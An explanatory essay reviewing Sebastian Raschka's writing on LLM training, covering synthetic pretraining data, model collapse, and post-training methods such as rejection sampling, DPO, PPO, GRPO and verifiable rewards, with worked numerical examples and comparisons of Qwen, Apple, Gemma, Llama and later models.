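Most of the synthetic text starts from something a person wrote. The team had models turn passages into exercises, criticise and revise their own answers, and write requests to match existing code. To select questions, the team generated several answers to each. They dropped a question if all the answers agreed, since it was probably too easy, or if none did, since it was probably too hard or unclear.

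Abdin and colleagues argue that text written by a language model is easier to learn from. A person may write the answer to a maths problem above the working, and a model that predicts the text in order must predict the answer before it has processed any of the reasoning. A language model also writes in order, so its solutions rarely put the answer first.

Repeating the synthetic text worked better than adding new web pages. Abdin and colleagues trained pairs of smaller models on equal numbers of tokens. They trained one model in each pair on 4 passes through the synthetic text and the other on 12, and used fresh web text for the remaining tokens. The models with 12 passes scored higher on MMLU.

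The team trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone, without any web pages, and compared it with the previous Phi model. The new model scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval, a coding test, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. When rewritten web pages made up half of the data, the gap on TriviaQA shrank to 7.7 points. The final mix therefore includes ordinary web text, although mixes with more synthetic text scored slightly better on average.

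In *Noteworthy AI Research Papers of 2024 (Part Two)*, Raschka (2025) offers two possible reasons for the weakness. Synthetic text may contain too few facts, or it may contain more false ones because the model that wrote it made things up. The result with rewritten pages fits both explanations, because a source page supplies facts and also makes the model less likely to invent them. Telling the two apart would require counting how often the facts in TriviaQA appear in the synthetic text and how often the text gets them wrong.

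Phi-4 scored 3.0 on SimpleQA, another test of factual questions, while its predecessor scored 7.6. Raschka suggests that Phi-4 may have been overfitted to older tests, since SimpleQA was new. Abdin and colleagues explain the drop more convincingly. During post-training, they taught the model to decline questions it could not answer, which lowered its score. Phi-4 also beat much larger models on mathematics competitions held after they had collected the data, so overfitting is unlikely to explain its strength in maths, at least.

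### The analogy with transfer learning

Raschka compares using high-quality training data to transfer learning, in which a developer adapts a model trained on one task to another. GPT-4o, which generated much of Phi-4's data, had already been extensively refined, and text from such a model could give a new one a "jumpstart". He predicted that synthetic data would let developers build base models with less data, or build better ones by adding it to their existing data, such as adding 40% synthetic tokens to Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens.

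Training on synthetic data is closer to distillation than to transfer learning, because the student model learns to predict the tokens its teacher chose and doesn't inherit the teacher's parameters. A student can outperform its teacher if developers filter the text well. Phi-4 scored 80.4 on the MATH competition problems, compared with 74.6 for its teacher, GPT-4o. Microsoft's team had checked answers by majority vote and run generated code against tests, so the training data was probably more reliable than GPT-4o's usual output.

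In later experiments on rewritten web pages, stronger generating models didn't always produce better training data, although they should have if the jumpstart came mainly from the generating model's abilities. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 models of three sizes rewrite the same pages. The 8-billion-parameter model's versions were better training data than the 3-billion model's. The 70-billion model's versions were no better than the 8-billion model's, and they were worse when the task was to rewrite pages in clear, polished English. The original web page seems to supply most of the knowledge in rewritten text, so the analogy suits Phi-4's exercises better than rewritten pages.

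### Later tests of the prediction

Kang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. They measured the next-token loss on a varied set of English texts. At least for the larger datasets, a model trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text needed five to ten times less training to reach the same loss as a model trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone brought no speed-up. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%.

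Raschka's example comes close to that share. If he meant 6 trillion synthetic tokens on top of 15 trillion others, they would make up 29% of the total. But Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated less synthetic text, and their largest model was less than a hundredth the size of the biggest Llama 3.1 model. They also compared synthetic text with unfiltered web pages, so part of the speed-up may come from cleaning up bad text, which developers can do more cheaply with filters.

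The data curation company DatologyAI reports similar gains in *BeyondWeb* (2025). It trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a mix that was 40% its own synthetic text. After 23 billion tokens, the model matched one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a public web dataset. DatologyAI sells this kind of data, and the comparison favours its product because the company rewrote carefully selected pages, while RedPajama has had little filtering.

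The team's smaller experiments are more informative. In these, 1-billion-parameter models trained on 20 billion tokens, half of them high-quality web text. Only the other half varied:

| Other half of the training data | Average accuracy on 14 tests |
| --- | --- |
| The same web text again | 45.5% |
| New web text of the same quality | 46.2% |
| Summaries of the same web text | 46.7% |
| Cosmopedia (textbooks, blog posts and stories written by a larger model) | 47.1% |
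| Rewritten low-quality web text | 48.6% |
| Rewritten versions of the same web text | 49.2% |
| BeyondWeb | 50.4% |

Rewriting existing training text helped more than finding an equal amount of new text. Even plain summaries nearly matched Cosmopedia, so part of the benefit may come from fitting more information into each token.

Both studies support Raschka's prediction that developers can train a model of a given quality on less data. However, this reduction applies only to the new model, since the text used to train the model that generates its data still had to be collected. The team's rewriting experiments relied on models such as Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and *BeyondWeb* acknowledges that a generator may add knowledge of its own.

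The evidence that synthetic data makes better base models is weaker at full scale. When each was trained on 180 billion tokens, DatologyAI's 8-billion-parameter model averaged 63.7% and the RedPajama model 56.6%. Kang and colleagues fitted curves to their results and project that most mixes with synthetic text would reach a lower loss than web text alone, even with unlimited data and model size. Neither study trained a model on close to 15 trillion tokens.

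### Model collapse

A model trained on another model's output may also inherit gaps. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a rare fact, and a model that has learned this frequency writes 1,000 documents. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, a new model trained only on those documents could not learn the fact, and neither could any model trained on its output. Over many rounds, the text becomes more uniform and the models get worse, which researchers call model collapse.

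*Strong Model Collapse*, a 2024 paper by Dohmatob and colleagues, found that as little as 1% synthetic data could cause collapse in a small model trained on children's stories. Kang and colleagues cite this finding, but their own experiments contradict it as a general rule, since rewritten pages lowered the loss even when they made up a third of the data.

In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the effect of synthetic textbooks depended heavily on their share of the training data. Training on textbooks alone, or on a mix that was two-thirds textbooks, led to a clearly higher loss than training on web text. The researchers see this as the pattern that theories of model collapse predict. But when textbooks made up one third of the mix, the model's loss fell below that of the model trained on web text after about 20 billion tokens.

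These experiments cover only one round, in which a model learns from text that another model wrote. Collapse in the original sense takes several rounds, and it could happen unintentionally as model output fills more of the web. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping human text in the training data, as Microsoft did for Phi-4, or by checking the output against something outside the model. Meta's researchers found that training the largest Llama 3.1 model on its own code did not help and could make it worse, so they ran the generated programs and used the results to correct errors in them.

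## Post-training by rejection sampling, DPO and reinforcement learning

Most post-training also relies on scoring the model's own output. After SFT, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training updates the model based on the scores. The methods Raschka compared in 2024 differ mainly in how they use the scores.

Suppose the prompt is "A train travels 150 km in 2 hours. What is its average speed?" and the model writes four answers:

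| Answer | Text | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 150 × 2 = 300 km/h | 0.2 |
| B | 150 km ÷ 2 h = 75 km/h | 0.9 |
| C | Roughly 70 km/h | 0.5 |
| D | That depends on the traffic | 0.4 |

### Three ways to use the scores

Rejection sampling keeps answer B, throws the others away and trains the model to reproduce B, exactly as in SFT. This is simple and stable, but the model learns nothing from its bad answers.

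DPO learns from a pair. In its online form, the training program takes the best and worst of the fresh answers, B and A, and makes B more probable relative to A. Offline DPO does the same with pairs that someone ranked before training began. The loss is

loss = −ln σ(β × m), with m = ln[π(B)/π_ref(B)] − ln[π(A)/π_ref(A)]

Here π(B) is the probability that the model gives to answer B after the prompt, and π_ref(B) is the same probability under the reference, a frozen copy of the model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

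At the start the two models are identical, so the margin m is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training raises m to 5, B becomes about 148 times as probable relative to A as it was at the start. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to −ln σ(0.5) = 0.47.

RLHF uses all four scores. It raises the probability of answers that score better than expected and lowers the probability of those that score worse. PPO, the classic algorithm, trains an extra network to estimate the expected score. Apple's team used a method that needs less compute, comparing each answer's score with the average of the other three. B then gets 0.9 − 0.37 = +0.53, A gets −0.40, D gets −0.13 and C gets 0. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, because the model being trained may otherwise drift towards strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

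### The four pipelines

The table's entries for Apple and Llama 3.1 follow Raschka's account. Those for Qwen 2 and Gemma 2 come from the developers' reports, *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) and *Gemma 2* by Riviere, Pathak and colleagues (2024).

| Family | SFT data | Preference tuning | Rejection sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2 | more than 500,000 examples, human and synthetic | offline DPO, then online DPO | for maths data |
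| Apple | human and synthetic | RLHF with mirror descent | with a committee of models |
| Gemma 2 | responses mostly from a larger model | RLHF with a much larger reward model | none mentioned |
| Llama 3.1 | human and synthetic | DPO, over several rounds | with a reward model |

Alibaba's team first trained Qwen 2 on stored preference pairs. In the online stage that followed, the model generated several answers, a reward model selected the best and the worst, and the team used DPO to train Qwen 2 on that pair. The team also used a special optimiser to limit what it calls the alignment tax, the loss of other abilities that comes with preference tuning.

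Apple's pipeline was the most elaborate. The team trained separate models with SFT, DPO, the related method IPO, and online reinforcement learning. People compared the models' responses, and Apple trained a reward model on their judgements. This committee of models then generated several responses to each prompt, and Apple used the reward model to select the one to train on. For the final RLHF, Apple replaced PPO with mirror descent policy optimization, which penalises each update for moving too far from the current model. Raschka reports that it worked better than PPO. Apple credits the committee method and mirror descent with a significant improvement in following instructions, but doesn't report how much each contributed. Raschka thinks the committee was feasible because the models had only about 3 billion parameters, but that size applies only to the on-device model, not the larger server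 model.

For Gemma 2, Google's researchers took prompts from people and from models, and had a larger model write most of the responses. They also trained Gemma 2 on text it had written itself, with the larger model's probabilities as the target. The reward model for RLHF was roughly ten times the size of the model whose responses it scored. Finally, they averaged the parameters of models from runs with different settings. If a parameter is 0.6 in one model and 0.8 in another, it is 0.7 in the merged model.

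For Llama 3.1, Meta's team ran several rounds of SFT and DPO, using rejection sampling to choose training material and averaging models in each round. (Raschka writes that the reward model helped to select "prompts", but rejection sampling selects responses.) Meta had used PPO for Llama 2 but gave it up because its researchers found such algorithms less stable and harder to scale.

### Rejection sampling as a "common staple"

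Raschka concluded that rejection sampling had become a staple of post-training. Three of the four model families do use it, but he counts Qwen 2 for the wrong reason, saying that its online DPO stage is often called rejection sampling. The two methods share a first step, but online DPO also trains on the worst answer, which rejection sampling discards.

Alibaba's team did use rejection sampling earlier in the process, a step Raschka's article leaves out. To build maths data, they had models write several solutions to each problem and kept those that reached the right answer by steps the model rated as reasonable. The team used these as SFT examples and paired correct with incorrect solutions to make preference data. For programming tasks, they ran the generated code against tests. In the example, such a filter would keep B because 75 is correct, whatever score the reward model gave it.

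Riviere and colleagues don't mention rejection sampling. Distillation may have served the same purpose, because the teacher's responses gave the student good examples with no need to select from the student's own.

### Safety data

These reports also describe safety data, which Raschka's article does not discuss. Alibaba's team wrote a set of principles and had models produce responses that followed or broke them, to create both SFT examples and preference pairs. Google's team filtered unsafe and toxic responses out of its synthetic data and used both SFT and RLHF to discourage content such as hate speech and instructions for self-harm. The team also found that examples of hedging and refusal improved factual accuracy without lowering other scores. On safety prompts, human raters preferred the responses of Google's 27-billion-parameter model 49.6% of the time and GPT-4o's 39.6% of the time.

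### DPO or PPO?

In August 2024, Raschka found no consensus among developers on whether DPO or RLHF was better. In the four pipelines, Alibaba and Meta relied on DPO, Google on RLHF, and Apple on both. He said SFT followed by DPO was nevertheless the most popular approach because it was easy to use.

That spring, in *How Good Are the Latest Open LLMs?* (2024), Raschka had reviewed *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* by Xu and colleagues (not the Xu behind Magpie). He later summarised it as finding that PPO tended to outperform DPO, and that DPO did worse when its preference pairs differed from the model's SFT data. He described PPO's edge as slight and thought that DPO's lower cost explained its popularity.

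Such a weakness can arise because the DPO loss depends only on the margin. The margin reaches 5 if B's log-probability rises by 5 and A's stays the same, but also if B's falls by 2 and A's falls by 7. In the second case, both answers become less probable, and the lost probability goes to other answers that are not in the data and may be worse than either. PPO is less exposed to this because the model keeps writing new answers and the reward model keeps scoring them.

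Fresh answers can help DPO in the same way, and both teams that chose it used them, Alibaba by adding the online stage and Meta by repeating the process over several rounds. Both also trained a reward model, although one of DPO's main attractions is that it needs none. The methods in use were therefore more alike than their names suggest. It was still unclear that year whether online DPO was worth the trouble. *RLHF roundup*, in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, notes that everyone recommended it but that it had not led to meaningfully better models.

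In November 2024 the research institute Allen AI released Tülu 3, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1. The institute's researchers compared DPO and PPO in experiments and then used both, DPO for preferences and PPO for problems with checkable answers. Raschka cites Apple's models as another example of combining the two algorithms, but by his own earlier account Apple had replaced PPO with mirror descent.

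### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

The Tülu 3 team named its last stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks the model's answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if wrong. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous with R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A variant called R1-Zero learned to do this from reinforcement learning alone, without SFT. The reward depended on the final answer and a simple format rule, so nobody had to judge the steps.

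DeepSeek used GRPO, which needs no extra network to estimate the expected score. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If only B is correct, the rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43, so B's advantage is 1.73 and the advantage of each other answer is −0.58. The update makes B more probable and the others less probable. GRPO also works with a reward model. With the original scores, B's advantage would be 1.57, and C's would be 0 because C scored exactly the average.

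If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Among the many refinements Raschka lists, one filters out such prompts. Another drops the division by the standard deviation, because dividing gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves. He says these changes made a huge difference in his own experiments, where bad updates no longer ruined his training runs. He mistakenly credits the R1 paper with introducing GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath*.

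RLVR made the choice between DPO and PPO less important, because both rely on preferences, which are expensive to collect. A program can check millions of answers, so developers can keep training for as long as they can pay for the computation. By Raschka's figures, turning the V3 base model into R1 cost about $294,000, while training V3 cost around $5 million.

*Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), published a month before R1, describes Alibaba's next model. The team raised the number of SFT examples from 500,000 to millions and again split reinforcement learning into an offline and an online stage. They still trained reasoning offline, because it is hard for a reward model to evaluate, and used the online stage for qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness. Once a program checked the answers instead, reasoning could be trained online too. Qwen3, the next generation, had a reinforcement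 learning stage just for reasoning.

Developers still use reward models where no program can check the answer. Moonshot AI, for example, trained Kimi K3 partly with learned reward models and comparisons between pairs of responses.

### Raschka's yearly priorities and his forecast

In his list of yearly priorities, Raschka names RLHF with PPO for 2022, SFT with LoRA for 2023, mid-training for 2024 and RLVR with GRPO for 2025. LoRA trains two small matrices in place of a full update to a large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, two rank-8 matrices contain about 66,000 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in a full update.

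DPO is missing, though Raschka had called it the most popular choice for preference tuning in 2024. For 2026 he expected developers to extend RLVR beyond maths and code, and to use more computation for each answer (inference scaling). One possible extension of RLVR is to have a second model score the explanation as well as the result. DeepSeek's researchers had tried rewarding individual steps for R1 and found the benefit too small to justify the extra computation.

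In January 2025, Raschka wrote that he expected a lot of future gains to come from post-training, and the list suggests he was right. Within weeks, R1 had started a year of such gains. He based the forecast on the previous summer's pipelines and did not single out RLVR. He had considered Tülu 3 as his paper of the month for November 2024, but chose a paper on numerical precision instead.

He also argues that progress comes from several independent sources, such as better data, post-training, inference scaling and tool use. This helpfully corrects the idea that one breakthrough explains all progress, but the sources are not fully independent. As he notes, RLVR teaches models to write longer responses, so it increases the computation used for each answer even if nobody intends it to.

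### Training a model to use more or less effort

By 2026 developers were training models to control that length. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, describes how recent open-weight models learned to offer settings such as low, medium and high. A common method is to charge for each token during reinforcement learning:

reward = correctness − (cost per token × number of tokens)

With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.9 and one of 5,000 tokens gets 0.5, so the model learns to be brief. With a tenth of that penalty, the rewards are 0.99 and 0.95, so a long answer is nearly as good. If the prompt states the effort level and the penalty changes with it, a single model can learn to write short answers at low effort and longer ones at high effort. Thinking Machines Lab did something like this for Inkling, on a scale from 0 to 1, but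 has not disclosed its exact formula.

DeepSeek V4 has three modes. "Non-think" answers directly, "Think High" reasons first, and "Think Max" reasons at greater length. DeepSeek trained specialist models for the modes, each by SFT followed by GRPO with its own context length and length penalty. The Think Max specialist got a longer context, a smaller penalty, and an instruction that begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted." This instruction selects behaviour that the model learned in training, so adding it to another model would not have the same effect. DeepSeek then combined these specialists, and others for particular subjects, into one model. Raschka could not work out from DeepSeek's report which specialist taught what.

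They combined them by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and learns to match a teacher's probabilities at every token. If the student starts writing answer D, the loss is high from the first words, whereas a reward comes only at the end. Google did this on a smaller scale for Gemma 2, which Raschka mentioned in half a sentence in 2024. It has since become a common last step. Moonshot merged nine specialists, one for each combination of three fields and three effort levels, into Kimi K3. The team behind GLM-5 used earlier versions of the model as teachers to recover abilities that had weakened over successive rounds of reinforcement learning. Interconnects reports that Nvidia used more than ten teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra, but that Microsoft instead trained three specialists for MAI-Thinking-1, fine-tuned a model on the text they wrote, and finished with another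 round of reinforcement learning.

Raschka does not say which approach is best, since finished models are as hard to compare fairly as they were in 2024.

### New abilities or existing ones

Developers also disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it use the ones it already has. The arithmetic of GRPO seems at first to favour the second view. If a model never solves a problem, every advantage is zero and it learns nothing from that problem. If it succeeds once in 20 attempts, RLVR can make it succeed routinely, but 100 samples from the original model would already have had a 99% chance of including at least one correct answer.

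In 2025 Yue and colleagues ran this kind of test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained with RLVR solved more problems than their base models when both had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when both had many attempts. In *ProRL*, also from 2025, Nvidia researchers trained a model for much longer on more varied tasks, and it did solve some problems that the base model failed however often it tried. The two findings are compatible, because a model that has mastered easier problems may start to succeed occasionally on harder ones, and RLVR can then reinforce those successes.

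*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, in Interconnects, argues that post-training can teach new skills but is far more efficient at drawing out existing ones, and that it is hard to know whether a skill is new. Google's figures for Gemma 2 suggest that its post-training, which predated RLVR, mostly drew out existing skills. It raised the 27-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 75.2 to 76.2 and its score on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, from 62.6 to 67.4. Riviere and colleagues suspect that the tuned models just understood formatted questions better.

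VibeThinker-3B, which the Chinese company Weibo released in June 2026, shows how much post-training can do for a small model. Raschka's *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* reports scores of 94.3 on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition and 80.2 on the coding test LiveCodeBench, close to those of much larger models. Weibo's team started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. They fine-tuned it on solutions from teacher models, then narrowed the data to long solutions to problems that an earlier VibeThinker model got wrong at least six times out of eight. Next, they applied reinforcement learning in maths, code and science, giving the most weight to problems that the model solved about half the time. They then distilled the results into one model and trained it to follow instructions.

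The model does less well on knowledge, scoring 70.2 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions on which several larger models scored above 80. According to The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*, Weibo's researchers conclude that reasoning relies on a few patterns that fit into a small model, but that broad knowledge doesn't fit. The model's reasoning ability could have come from reinforcement learning, Alibaba's pretraining or the teachers' solutions. Raschka points out that the team did not test every stage separately, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

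In September 2026 Raschka wrote that he would invest in post-training existing open-weight models, and he gave Fireworks' Ember-1 as an example of reasoning that uses fewer tokens. This is sensible advice for anyone without a large laboratory's budget, because the base model's developer has already paid for pretraining. The choice of base model also matters a lot, since post-training is cheapest when the model already has the desired ability.
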